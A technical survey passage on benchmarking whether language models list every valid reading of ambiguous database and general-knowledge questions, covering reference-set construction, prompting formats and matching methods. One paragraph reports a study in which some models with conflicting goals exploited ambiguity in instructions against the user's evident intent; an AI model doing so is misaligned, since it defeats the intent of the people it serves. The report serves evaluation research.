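# Scoring whether a language model lists every valid interpretation of an ambiguous request

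## Ambiguous requests and the task of listing their interpretations

A request to a language model is ambiguous when it has at least two valid readings that lead to different answers. For example, a user might ask a system that searches a hotel database to "return the rating of each hotel". "Rating" may mean the number of stars a hotel holds, the score its guests gave it on booking websites, or both. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses this example to illustrate ambiguity in text-to-SQL parsing, which turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Each of the three readings needs its own query, and each query returns different data. A model can list all three readings, with an answer to each, instead of choosing one. Several benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) record more than one valid answer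 to the same question, so they can be used to score such a list.

An *interpretation* is one reading of a request, specific enough to have a single correct answer. "How many stars does each hotel have?" is an interpretation of the hotel request, but "How good is each hotel?" is not, because it leaves open the same choice between stars and reviews. The *reference set*, written G, contains the interpretations, or their answers, that a benchmark counts as valid. For the hotel request, G has three members. The *predicted set*, written P, contains the distinct interpretations or answers that the model returns, with duplicates merged. Suppose a model returns the star count, the "official hotel class" and the guest score, and the first two produce the same data. P then has two members and is missing the reading that combines stars with reviews.

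Context can remove an ambiguity. For a database question, the context is the stored values and the schema, which is the layout of tables and columns. If the hotel table held star ratings but nothing about guest reviews, the request would have one valid reading. For a question in a conversation, the context is the text under discussion and what the speakers have already said. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, defines ambiguity formally. For a given database, a function f maps a question s to a set of non-equivalent queries, one for each valid reading, and s is ambiguous when f(s) has at least two members. Two queries are non-equivalent if they produce different results when run, ignoring differences in layout. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) applies the same test to questions about a passage of text.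 Its models must return pairs of an interpretation and its answer, with at most five pairs per request.

Requiring that the answers differ keeps the task manageable. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite a collection of parsed sentences, 5% of which have at least 650,000 possible analyses when every way of reading words like "each" and "every" is counted separately. Nobody could list them all, and hardly any would matter to a reader. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded an ambiguity only where it changed the judgement of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then showed the readings to nine crowdworkers per example, usually with a close paraphrase mixed in as a decoy. On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every true reading. Recognising a reading is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so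 this result is better evidence that the listed readings are real than that the lists are complete.

### Kinds of ambiguity

*Scope ambiguity* arises from words such as "each", "every" and "all". In *AMBROSIA* the question "What activities does each gym offer?" has two readings. The system could list everything each gym offers, gym by gym, or return only the activities that all the gyms have in common, which in the example database is yoga.

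In *attachment ambiguity*, it is unclear which part of a sentence a phrase describes. A user who asks for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" contract may want both groups limited to that contract, or may want screenwriters on any contract and only the editors limited to work-for-hire. The SQL queries for two such interpretations can differ only by a pair of brackets. For the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the condition "(horror or thriller) and 20M budget" applies the budget to both genres. Without the brackets, SQL applies the budget only to the thrillers and returns every horror film, whatever its budget.

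In *AMBROSIA*, a term is vague if it could refer to several things in the database. A question about someone's "banking institution" may concern the bank, a particular branch, or both. The hotel request is vague in the same way. Linguists usually distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the difference with "harmful", which is ambiguous because it has several separate meanings (physical, emotional or reputational harm), and "tall", which is vague because it has one meaning but no definite height at which it starts to apply. The benchmarks often ignore this difference, and Saparina and Lapata say in a footnote that they treat vagueness as a type of ambiguity for simplicity.

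The merger causes no problem for the bank question, because the tables in the database limit the readings to three. It would cause one for "tall", since countless heights could serve as the cut-off and no list could be complete. Some everyday requests have the same problem. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the "best" smartwatches without naming a standard of quality. Listing every interpretation makes sense as a task only when the context or a benchmark convention narrows the possibilities to a few.

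*Unclear reference* occurs when a pronoun or name could refer to more than one person or thing. If a story mentions a husband and a son, "What is his name?" has two answers. Similarly, a question about when "the Giants" last reached the playoffs could be about the football team or the baseball team.

Many requests leave out a *time or place*. Su and Cardie (2026) point out in *Knowing but Not Showing* that "Who was the president?" has no single answer without a year. Similarly, the date on which *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018 depends on whether the user means the American or the British broadcast. Some evidence suggests that such omissions are common in practice. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI system that searches the literature and writes reports. They found 176 cases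 in which a researcher reworded a query to add missing information. The most frequent omission, in 45% of these cases, was a limit on the question, such as its period, place, population or field. The sample of three people is small, but their queries came from real work.

A question can have several gaps at once. "Who is the richest club in the championship?", from the widely used question-answering benchmark Natural Questions, leaves open which championship, what "richest" measures and at what date. With only two plausible ways to fill each gap, it would have eight interpretations. The benchmark accepts only Manchester City, so the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Leicester City, counted as an error. Huang and colleagues used an automatic classifier on samples from four such benchmarks and found that it labelled between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions as underspecified, meaning that their interpretation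 could not be settled without more information. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 71% of one set of labelled questions and 77% of another.

### Four ways to respond

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three responses to an ambiguous request: guess what the user meant and answer that, answer several plausible readings, or ask the user to clarify. A model that guesses may or may not say what it assumed, and this difference matters a good deal to the user.

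A model can pick one interpretation without saying so, for example by returning a column of star ratings and nothing else. This reply is the quickest to read, and the user loses nothing if the guess is right. A best guess may also be good enough when little depends on the answer. However, the user may not notice if the model has guessed wrong and answered a different question.

The model can instead answer one reading and state its assumption, for instance by adding that it took "rating" to mean stars. This makes the answer only a clause longer. A user who wanted guest reviews can then see the mismatch, but they have to write again to get the answer, and they learn about the other readings only if the model mentions them.

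A list gives all the readings with their answers in one reply. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, the model would give one figure for the men's team and another for the women's. The user needs no second message but has more to read and must pick out the right entry, which is awkward on a small screen and worse when a voice assistant reads the list aloud. Saparina and Lapata set their limit of five pairs because most ambiguous cases in the existing datasets fit within it, and they suggest that asking the user a question may work better when there are more. They also distinguish a list from a long answer that blends several readings into running text. Blended text often leaves unclear which answer belongs to which reading, and it may be impossible for database queries, since two readings can require tables of different shapes.

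The last option is a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean stars or guest reviews?" It is short, and a good one leads to the answer the user wanted. But it delays any answer by at least one exchange, and models sometimes ask useless questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured this trade-off with a simulated user that could reveal only a fixed set of preferences. On questions from AmbigQA, a benchmark of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation when it had no guidance about ambiguity. Telling it to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity reduced this to 0.28 but lengthened the average conversation from 1.90 turns to 4.20. The model also repeated a question, or asked about something already settled, 1.83 times per conversation, up from 0.12. Because the user was simulated,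 these figures don't show how much the extra questions would bother a person.

The best response depends on the setting. Berant and colleagues score a conversation as the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and a penalty for each word of the reply. Asking a question or listing interpretations is then worthwhile if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for the question or the extra words. Someone at a desk might set a low penalty for words and a high one for questions, while a driver would probably do the reverse.

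By default, models mostly give a single direct answer to an ambiguous request, and the user cannot see that the model chose an interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a hiring manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified", a word that could refer to productivity, leadership or fit with a team. If the model settles on one meaning and returns only a name, the manager may take a debatable judgement for an objective assessment. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested models that had a goal in conflict with the user's, and found that some of the stronger models could use an ambiguity in an instruction against its evident intent. In most of the scenarios these models identified that intent correctly when asked about it, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The behaviour varied from model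 to model and the scenarios were artificial, so it is unclear how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. An explicit list of readings would at least let the user see the alternatives.

### A strict question and a lenient one

A model's list can be scored strictly, by whether it includes all the valid interpretations, or leniently, by whether it includes at least one. *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, by Saparina and Lapata, reports both measures, under the names full and single interpretation coverage. An even stricter test would also require that the list contain nothing else. For the hotel request, a reply that gives only the star ratings passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. Because an ambiguous request has at least two interpretations, a model that always gives exactly one valid interpretation would have a perfect lenient score and a strict score of zero.

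## Building the reference set of valid interpretations

Every score for a list of readings compares that list with the reference set G, so a mistake in G causes a mistake in the score. Many benchmarks keep only one reference answer per question, which is enough if the question has one valid reading. If it has two, a model that correctly answers one can be marked wrong because the reference answer is for the other.

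### What a single reference answer hides

BIRD and Spider, two standard text-to-SQL benchmarks, pair each question with one reference query. A model passes if its query returns the same result. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, audited both benchmarks for choices about calculation that the questions leave open, such as whether to return one row or all rows tied for first place, or whether to count rows or distinct things. They called a question open if neither its wording nor BIRD's hints contained a word that settles the choice, such as "all" or "distinct". They then edited the reference query to follow the other reading and ran both versions.

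In BIRD's development data, they found 664 open questions for which this edit made sense. The two queries returned different results on 156 of them, which is 23% of the open questions and about one in ten of all the development questions.

One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner at bank AB. A query for this has to join the accounts to their transactions, which produces one row for each matching transaction, so an account with 40 of them appears 40 times. BIRD's reference query counts the rows and returns 2,260, while a query that counts each account once returns 55. A model that answers 55 is therefore marked wrong.

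Many readers would say that 55 is the only correct answer, since the question asks about accounts. If they are right, BIRD's reference is wrong and the question isn't ambiguous. Xu and colleagues tried to separate suspected errors like this from true second readings, but someone has to judge each case.

To measure the effect on scores, four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, were given 137 BIRD questions on which a reading other than BIRD's changed the answer. Two of the authors then checked the readings and judged both valid for 79 questions. Of the models' 316 answers to those questions, 80 (25%) matched BIRD's reference answers. Another 99 matched the other reading, so accepting both raised accuracy to 57%. On 17 questions, all four models gave the reading that BIRD marks wrong. For example, when asked for the tallest superhero, they returned the two heroes who tie for first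 place, while BIRD's reference answer has only one.

These 79 questions are a selected group, so overall BIRD scores would rise by much less than 32 points. But a faulty query would seldom happen to return exactly the other reading's result, so giving each model two chances does not fully explain the rise.

The audit also found that different groups of authors settle the same choice differently. When a question asks for an extreme value, such as the tallest or the cheapest, the references written by BIRD's and Spider's own authors return a single row in over 90% of open cases. In Geo and Restaurants, two older datasets included in Spider, the references do so in only 21 of 247 cases. When a question asks for a count, BIRD's references usually count joined rows, as in the North Bohemia example, but those from the older Academic, IMDB and Yelp datasets do so in none of 39 cases. A model with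 one consistent policy on ties will be marked right in one part of Spider and wrong in another. Each group also follows the same conventions in its training and development data, so a model that sees training examples can learn them and score higher without understanding the questions any better.

General-knowledge benchmarks have the same weakness. Natural Questions has five sets of answers for each test question, and two sets for the same question matched only 49.2% of the time. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguous questions, though the figure also counts different wordings of the same answer as mismatches.

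### When two queries count as two readings

*AMBROSIA* formally defines f(s) as the set of queries that fit a question s and return different results. For a database question, the reference set G is f(s), so a benchmark needs more than one reference query whenever f(s) contains more than one query.

Under this definition, ambiguity depends on the stored data as well as the wording. On 508 of BIRD's 664 open questions, the two readings gave the same result, so those questions count as unambiguous for now. Adding a hero as tall as the current tallest would make "Who is the tallest superhero?" ambiguous. Updating a benchmark's databases therefore requires rebuilding its reference sets.

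Saparina and Lapata also exclude choices about missing values and about which extra columns to show, because they want to study ambiguity that comes from language. Xu and colleagues treat missing values as an open choice, so the same question on the same database can need two references in their benchmark but only one in Saparina and Lapata's.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for rewriting an ambiguous general-knowledge question into one question per reading. Each rewrite must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be a valid answer to the original question, and two rewrites with the same answer count as the same reading. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", adding "in the 1967 film" gives Sterling Holloway, and adding "in the 2016 film" gives Scarlett Johansson. A rewrite that asks who voiced Mowgli fails the second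 condition, because its answer is not a valid answer to the question about the snake.

If every valid answer has at least one such rewrite, these conditions match answers one-to-one with groups of equivalent rewrites. Each group has one answer, and no two groups share an answer, because the third condition would have merged them. A benchmark can then store either the answers or the readings, and G has the same size either way.

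However, defining readings by their answers can merge readings that differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that "What is the tallest building in the world?" could be about height to the building's tip or to its highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, the two readings merge into one, although a follow-up question about its height would separate them again. The conditions can also let in a rewrite with an unrelated meaning. Sterling Holloway also voiced Disney's Winnie the Pooh, so a question about Pooh would technically count as a reading of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say it does not arise in practice because they write each rewrite from the original question.

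None of these definitions includes a method for finding the readings. The function f returns the queries that "fit" a question, and whoever builds a benchmark has to decide which ones fit.

### Four ways to collect several readings

The most direct method is to have people search for the readings. For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues gave paid workers 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, along with a search box that covered English Wikipedia. A worker looked for every plausible answer and, if there were several, rewrote the question for each one with as few changes as possible. In the development and test data, two workers did this for each question, and if their answers differed, a third worker accepted, rejected or combined them. In the training data, one worker handled each question and nobody checked the work.

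This method finds ambiguities that the wording of a question doesn't reveal. Someone who asks which season Meredith and Derek get married in on *Grey's Anatomy* probably expects one answer, but the couple marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. The questions also come from real users who were not trying to be ambiguous.

Workers miss some valid readings, and as Min and colleagues say, it is hard to know when a search for readings is complete. They compared the two workers' lists using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if two lists match exactly, and the average was 60.8. For 24% of questions, one worker had missed a reading or included an invalid one. The checked lists were more reliable, with an average F1 of 89.0 against Min and colleagues' own judgements on a sample of 50. Questions with several answers make up 47% of the training data but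 just over half of the development data, probably because a single worker finds fewer readings.

The sets also vary widely in size. Su and Cardie counted 2,460 rewrites for 575 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, an average of about 4.3 per question. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, found between 2 and 46 per question. They dropped the 417 questions with more than six because they wanted to combine all the answers to a question into one readable paragraph.

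Another method is to keep the question and edit the database so that the question has two valid interpretations. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) edited Spider's databases this way to create the AmbiQT benchmark, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) lists the four kinds of edit: adding a column with a synonymous name, adding a table with a synonymous name, splitting information across tables, and storing precomputed totals or averages. For example, if a staff table has a "salary" column and the edit adds one called "pay", a question about what each person earns has two reference queries, one for each column.

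Bhaskar and colleagues create the ambiguity in AmbiQT themselves, so they know both references without having to search for them. The method also scales well. Saparina and Lapata count 23,295 ambiguous questions in AmbiQT and 1,277 in *AMBROSIA*. However, the databases can look odd. Saparina and Lapata cite a film database with a "Screenwriters" table and an identical one called "Scriptwriters", a duplicate that a designer would be unlikely to include. If the copy holds the same rows, both queries return the same result, so the question has only one reading by *AMBROSIA*'s definition. Any other choice that a Spider question leaves open, such as how to treat ties, presumably stays open in AmbiQT, with both references following Spider's choice. Bhaskar and colleagues say that real databases may contain more ambiguity, and more kinds of it.

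*AMBROSIA* generates new databases around each ambiguity instead of altering existing ones. Saparina and Lapata chose 16 subject areas, such as banking and health, and asked a small language model for concepts that would support a given type of ambiguity. For scope ambiguity, for example, they needed several gyms that offer several classes, including one class offered by every gym. They inspected 1,883 suggestions by hand and kept 881. The model then wrote the commands to create and fill the tables. After removing databases that failed to run or looked unnatural, they had 846.

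People wrote the questions and put each reading into words. For scope and attachment ambiguity, they worked from templates, with the reference queries already prepared. For vague questions, the researchers temporarily merged two tables, such as "Bank" and "Branch", into one called "Banking Institution", and an expert wrote a question and a query for this simpler database. The researchers then restored the original tables, which made the question ambiguous between bank, branch and both. They also ran the queries for every question to confirm that each returned a result and that no two results were the same.

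*AMBROSIA* therefore covers ambiguities of sentence structure, which synonymous columns cannot produce. It also has a written interpretation for every reference query, so people can inspect the readings without knowing SQL. But the design fixes the number of readings in advance, at two for scope and attachment and two or three for vague questions. If a question supports another reading, such as a different way of handling ties, G will not include it. The databases are also tidier than real ones, with clear names and only three to five rows per table on average. Saparina and Lapata warn that some of the written interpretations may be unclear or unnatural.

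Xu and colleagues built their test sets, called SpecBridge, by varying one calculation at a time on unmodified databases. They first collected choices that had caused models to fail BIRD and Spider questions. A program then generated a new query, and a language model proposed changing one step to reflect one of those choices. The researchers kept the pair only if the two queries returned different results. One request asks for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. Neither the column names nor the grammar of the request reveals this ambiguity, so AmbiQT and AMBROSIA would miss it.

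The two queries differ in a single step, so it is clear exactly how the readings differ. Xu and colleagues also wrote a specific request for each reading, so they can test whether a model can compute a reading that it left out. This control makes the reference sets narrow. Each set has two readings, even if a third calculation would be reasonable, and no request is ambiguous in two ways at once. The sets also exclude ambiguity about which column a word refers to, because a program cannot identify from a reference query which other columns the word might fit.

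### How plausible a reading must be

Almost any request has some far-fetched reading, so a benchmark needs a minimum plausibility for valid readings, and the sources set very different ones. Tang and colleagues formally define the valid answers as all those with a probability above zero, which would admit readings that hardly anyone intends. Min and colleagues asked for "equally plausible" answers, a standard that few sets can fully meet. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes, but the American reading is much more likely. Applied strictly, the "equally plausible" standard would exclude the Canadian and Australian readings, which a threshold of zero would include.

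Xu and colleagues used a standard between these extremes, asking whether a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. Their automatic checks, which included two language models as reviewers, passed 307 candidate sets. Two of the researchers then reviewed these without seeing any model's results and kept 232, or 76%. In most of the rejected sets, the wording already favoured one reading or a convention determined which one was meant. For example, they rejected all 17 sets about whether a date range includes its endpoints. Each of those requests used the word "between", which includes both ends in SQL, and 254 of 255 comparable BIRD and Spider references followed that rule. They also rejected cases where a verb such as "clears" already implied that a value must exceed the cutoff. The language models had approved all these sets, so automatic review alone would have kept them in the benchmark.

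They then kept a type of choice only if at least 1% of the open BIRD and Spider questions had a reference that followed the less common reading, which left 204 sets. Other researchers can check this rule, but it reflects the habits of people who write benchmarks, which may differ from those of people who query databases at work. It also applies to a whole type of choice, so it doesn't show whether the rarer reading is plausible for a particular request.

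Another option is to drop the disputed cases. Nahum and colleagues needed reliable labels to test whether measures of uncertainty can detect ambiguous questions, so they removed AmbigQA questions on which the annotators disagreed about whether there was more than one answer. They then reduced the ambiguous group to the size of the unambiguous one, which left 1,660 questions, half of each kind. Dropping the disputed questions makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, since models, like people, probably have the most trouble with those questions. A score on the remaining questions is little evidence of how well a model handles the disputed ones.

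Careful reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a valid interpretation. Tang and colleagues reviewed AmbigQA by hand and rejected questions whose listed readings changed what the original asked. One was "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which AmbigQA lists different answers for different years. They argue that "latest" has one answer and that adding a year asks something else. But Min and colleagues had told AmbigQA's workers to write versions for up to three recent events when the answer depended on when someone asked the question. They set the limit because the list could otherwise grow indefinitely. Tang and colleagues also rejected a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began, since a complete reply gives both the date and the place. They kept "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" because botanists and cooks would answer differently.

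Language models do not settle such disputes either. Xu and colleagues asked two models to explain why the original wording of certain BIRD and Spider questions had led to wrong answers. One attributed the errors to an open choice in 16 cases and the other in 35, and the two models agreed on the cause for only 53% of the questions. A benchmark that relies on a single reviewer, whether a person or a model, partly measures agreement with that reviewer's threshold.

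### Incomplete and overfull sets

If the reference set G lacks a valid reading, a model that lists that reading is scored as if it had invented it. One AmbigQA question asks what year computers first contained chips, and its only reference answer is 1962. Min and colleagues later noted that 1962 is the year of the first prototype and that production machines followed in 1974. A model that lists and explains both years has a precision of one half and fails set equality, while a model that gives the less complete answer, 1962 alone, has a perfect score on both measures.

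For 29.4% of AmbigQA's development questions, the reference set does not contain the answer from Natural Questions. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these questions and found that AmbigQA lacked a reasonable answer in four. They could find only readings that were in Natural Questions or that they noticed themselves, so they may have missed others.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by not penalising extra answers to an open request. They check only whether both reference readings appear, and they measure precision separately, on requests that have just one valid reading. When a request is open, the model can therefore add a correct third reading without losing points, but it can also add an invented one.

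An overfull set contains readings that the request does not support, or lists the same reading more than once. One AmbigQA question asks when *The Haves and the Have Nots* started. The title belongs to a 2011 stage play and a 2013 television series, but the original set also includes the dates of three episodes from 2017. If each date counts as a member, G has five members, and a model that gives the two sensible answers has a recall of 2/5. To reach set equality, it would also have to list three dates that no reasonable user wants.

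Duplicates cause a similar problem. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", the original set has six rewrites but only two answers: Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. Once duplicates are merged, a model's list has two members, so it can't match all six rewrites one to one. A limit on list length can also make a large set impossible to cover. Under the maximum of five readings that Saparina and Lapata allow in their work on question answering, no model could cover a set of six or one of 46.

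If the reference set is missing a valid reading, a model that lists that reading loses precision, and full recall becomes easier to reach. If the set includes a spurious reading, a model that correctly leaves it out loses recall, while one that makes the same mistake as the annotators is rewarded. Both errors distort set equality. The at-least-one score is much less sensitive to them, because a single sound reference is usually enough for a model to pass.

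Tang and colleagues repaired such errors by hand in 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. They removed unsupported rewrites, merged duplicates, added missing readings and corrected wrong answers. Using their method of generating and checking answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini matched the whole reference set on 54.0% of the repaired questions and 27.6% of 1,000 ordinary AmbigQA questions. Both tests counted only the reference answers that the model could reliably give when asked the rewritten question. The repaired questions were also hand-picked, so better references may explain only part of the difference. Tang and colleagues do not guarantee that even the repaired sets are complete.

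## Eliciting a list and matching it to the reference set

To score a model, a researcher has to get a list from it and then decide which entries match the reference set G. Choices at either step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Asking for the list

The most direct approach is to instruct the model to give every reading. For the first tests on *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata warned models that a question might be ambiguous and told them to write a SQL query for each possible interpretation. A prompt can also allow several readings without requiring all of them. In their later work on intent, Saparina and Lapata asked for one interpretation if the question was clear, and for "multiple plausible interpretations", up to five, if it was not. A model that gives only two plausible readings follows that instruction but fails the all-found score if G has three members.

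With either prompt, the model has to notice the ambiguity before it can list anything. A fixed budget removes this step, because the researcher gives an ordinary prompt and takes the k most probable outputs, however many readings the question has. Saparina and Lapata tried this with k = 5, using beam search, which keeps several high-probability outputs instead of one. They report no precision for these runs, because the model always returns five queries and G never has more than three. If the five are distinct and G has two members, precision cannot exceed 40%.

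The format changed how some models compared. When told to write a query for each reading, Meta's CodeLlama-70B and Llama3-8B had almost the same recall on ambiguous questions, 17.9% and 18.0%. With five beam outputs, CodeLlama's recall rose to 25.4% and Llama3-8B's to 19.9%. CodeLlama's all-found score was 0.1% in both formats, so the beam outputs helped it find one reading more often but almost never the whole set.

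Repeated sampling also uses an ordinary prompt, but the researcher runs it several times and pools the different answers. This works only if the model's choice of reading varies between runs, which Saparina and Lapata found it seldom did. Comparisons with sampling also need to state the number of runs, because more runs can raise recall. In *A²SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a question-answering system that can search Wikipedia and return several answers at once. On AmbigQA, their 7-billion-parameter version had a recall of 43.2% in one run. ReSearch-7B, which returns one answer per run, had a recall of 35.4% in one run and 42.8% in three.

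Finally, the model can list the readings in words before answering each one. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata asked Llama-3.1 8B for all the queries at once, and it found every reading for 0.9% of *AMBROSIA*'s ambiguous questions. When Llama listed the readings first, the figure was 16.9%, but a larger model that specialises in code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, then wrote the queries, so the format alone does not explain the gain. Asking Llama to review its own list lowered the figure to 5.9%, because it removed some valid readings.

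Saparina and Lapata's later work on intent has a cleaner comparison, in which the same model writes queries with or without an interpretation beside each. Adding interpretations raised the all-found score of Qwen3 235B Instruct on *AMBROSIA* from 8.4% to 18.3%. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, it helped little on ambiguous questions and reduced the share of reference queries found on clear ones from 58.3% to 22.0%. A format that suits a large model may therefore understate what a small one can do.

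The wording of individual questions can matter too. SecEval is a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark in which 927 questions have more than one correct option. It scores replies to these questions by set equality, though the questions are not ambiguous requests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited SecEval and seven other cybersecurity benchmarks. SecEval's general instruction is to "select the correct answers", but some questions are worded as if they had only one correct answer. The eight models that produced readable replies gave a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions.

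Suppose the correct options are A and C, and the model replies "A". This reply gets zero under set equality, the same as the wrong reply "B". It gets one half under recall and full marks under the at-least-one score. Berriche and colleagues attribute the single-letter replies to the conflict in wording, but some may come from models that recognised only one correct option, and set equality cannot distinguish the two causes.

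### Reading the output and merging duplicates

Matching begins with a program parsing the model's text into separate entries. Saparina and Lapata make this easier by requiring a numbered heading for each interpretation, with its answer underneath. Less structured setups can lose entries. Berriche and colleagues describe a task that asks for a set of attack techniques, but its program reads only the last line of the reply and ignores any technique named earlier. Another benchmark stops the model at its first line break. One model reached a line break while still reasoning and returned nothing, and a model that put each interpretation on its own line would lose all but the first.

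The scorer also needs a rule for replies that the program cannot parse. On one task of 1,000 questions, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two parseable replies, both correct. The benchmark excludes unparseable replies from its total, so it reports 100%, while counting every question gives 0.2%. For a list of interpretations, the equivalent of counting every question is to treat an unparseable reply as an empty predicted set. This penalises a formatting error as heavily as not knowing the answer, so Berriche and colleagues recommend also reporting the rate of unparseable replies.

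The next step is to merge duplicates. For database questions, a program can run the queries and merge those that return the same result. When asked for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, a model trained by Saparina and Lapata listed five interpretations. Four applied the budget the same way and differed only in how their SQL was written. After merging, the predicted set P contains just the two valid readings. Without merging, three of the five entries would count as surplus, and precision would be 40% instead of 100%.

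Text answers have no result to compare, so merging them requires judging whether they mean the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues built their training data, they used a language model to group equivalent answers, such as "five" with "5" and "NDZ" with "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma". These groups included 28.6% of the candidate answers, so a scorer that merges only identical strings would probably leave many duplicates in P.

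Merging can also hide a reading that the model listed. If the model correctly describes two readings but writes the same query for both, the results are identical, so P has only one member even though a user would see two readings.

### Comparing a prediction with a reference

The scorer then compares every member of P with every member of G. For database questions, the usual method is execution match, which runs both queries in a pair and checks whether they return the same result. It accepts any correct way of writing a query, but it can also accept a wrong query that happens to return the right data.

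*The Stochastic Shift* (2026), for example, describes a query that lacked a required DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes repeated rows. The test database contained no repeats, so the result was the same without it. It also reports a query that combined two results with UNION DISTINCT, which removes repeated rows, instead of UNION ALL, which keeps them. The output on the test data was again the same. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that a query missing the condition "salary above 50,000" passes if everyone in the table earns more than that, and that many unrelated queries match because they all return nothing.

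Two queries are strictly equivalent only if they return the same result on every valid database (*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, 2025), but Spider and BIRD test each pair on just one. One remedy is to add at least four variants of each database, designed to expose differences. A stricter one uses formal verification to search for a database on which the two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (2025) applied this check to CSC-32B, the system that ranked first under the official test, and its accuracy fell from 71.32% to 58.80%. A further cross-check lowered it to 57.82% and moved the system to fourth place. In total, 207 of its 1,533 queries had passed the official test but returned a different result from the reference on some other database. In a sample of 50, some of the differences came from ambiguous questions or faulty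 reference queries rather than mistakes by the system.

Lists are particularly prone to chance matches, because each extra query could match a reference by chance. *AMBROSIA*'s small tables probably add to the risk. Testing on more databases would reduce it, but researchers would have to rebuild G for the new data.

Execution match also rejects some correct queries. Saparina and Lapata saw models add an ID column nobody asked for, which changes the result even if the rest of the query expresses the intended reading. If a user asks for any one of the oldest people, two correct queries can return different people. The problem is much worse for queries that call a language model while they run. On one database system with this feature, *The Stochastic Shift* found that execution match accepted 36.0% of the valid queries.

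For text answers, the simplest test is exact match, where a prediction counts only if it is identical to the reference or a listed alias. Word overlap gives partial credit. It is usually measured with an F1 score, computed from the share of the prediction's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the prediction. Word overlap gives a score of zero when two phrases mean the same thing but share no words, as in Saparina and Lapata's example of "the early Polish state" and "Poland". It also gives credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. If the reference is "season 5", the answer "season 7" scores 0.5.

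A judge model can recognise paraphrases that word overlap misses, and the choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. Saparina and Lapata scored the same outputs both ways on Abg-CoQA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions in conversations about a passage. By word overlap, Qwen3 235B Instruct scored 55.2 on ambiguous questions and the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, scored 47.8. With the judge, the Thinking version had the higher recall, 66.2% against 63.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version of A²SEARCH averaged 48.4% on four benchmarks by exact match and 62.7% with a judge.

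Judges also make mistakes. Saparina and Lapata used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge and compared it with the 235-billion-parameter version. The two models' accuracy as judges differed by 1.4% on average, and the smaller one was usually stricter, rejecting rewordings that were correct but not obvious. Saparina and Lapata had also trained the smaller model to produce the lists, so the judge and the system it assessed may have made some of the same mistakes.

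Other cases have no clear answer. One question in A²SEARCH asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died, and Zhang and colleagues count "Constantinople" and "Çırağan Palace", a palace in that city, as two valid answers. A lenient judge might accept either one as a match for the other and so credit the model with a reading it never gave.

### Pairing predictions with references

Once every comparison has a score, the scorer has to decide which prediction counts for which reference. Let S(i, j) be the similarity between prediction i and reference j. Let M be a set of pairs in which no prediction and no reference appears more than once. Saparina and Lapata choose the M with the highest total similarity:

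M* = argmax over M of Σ S(i, j), summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

This problem is called maximum-weight bipartite matching, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it without trying every combination. Saparina and Lapata note that there are at most five readings, so a program could also try every combination.

Suppose a passage names two states that ruled Silesia at different times, and a user asks "What other state ruled it?" G contains "Greater Moravia" and "Holy Roman Empire". The model answers "Greater Moravia", "Moravia" and "Roman Empire", and nobody has merged the first two. The word-overlap scores are:

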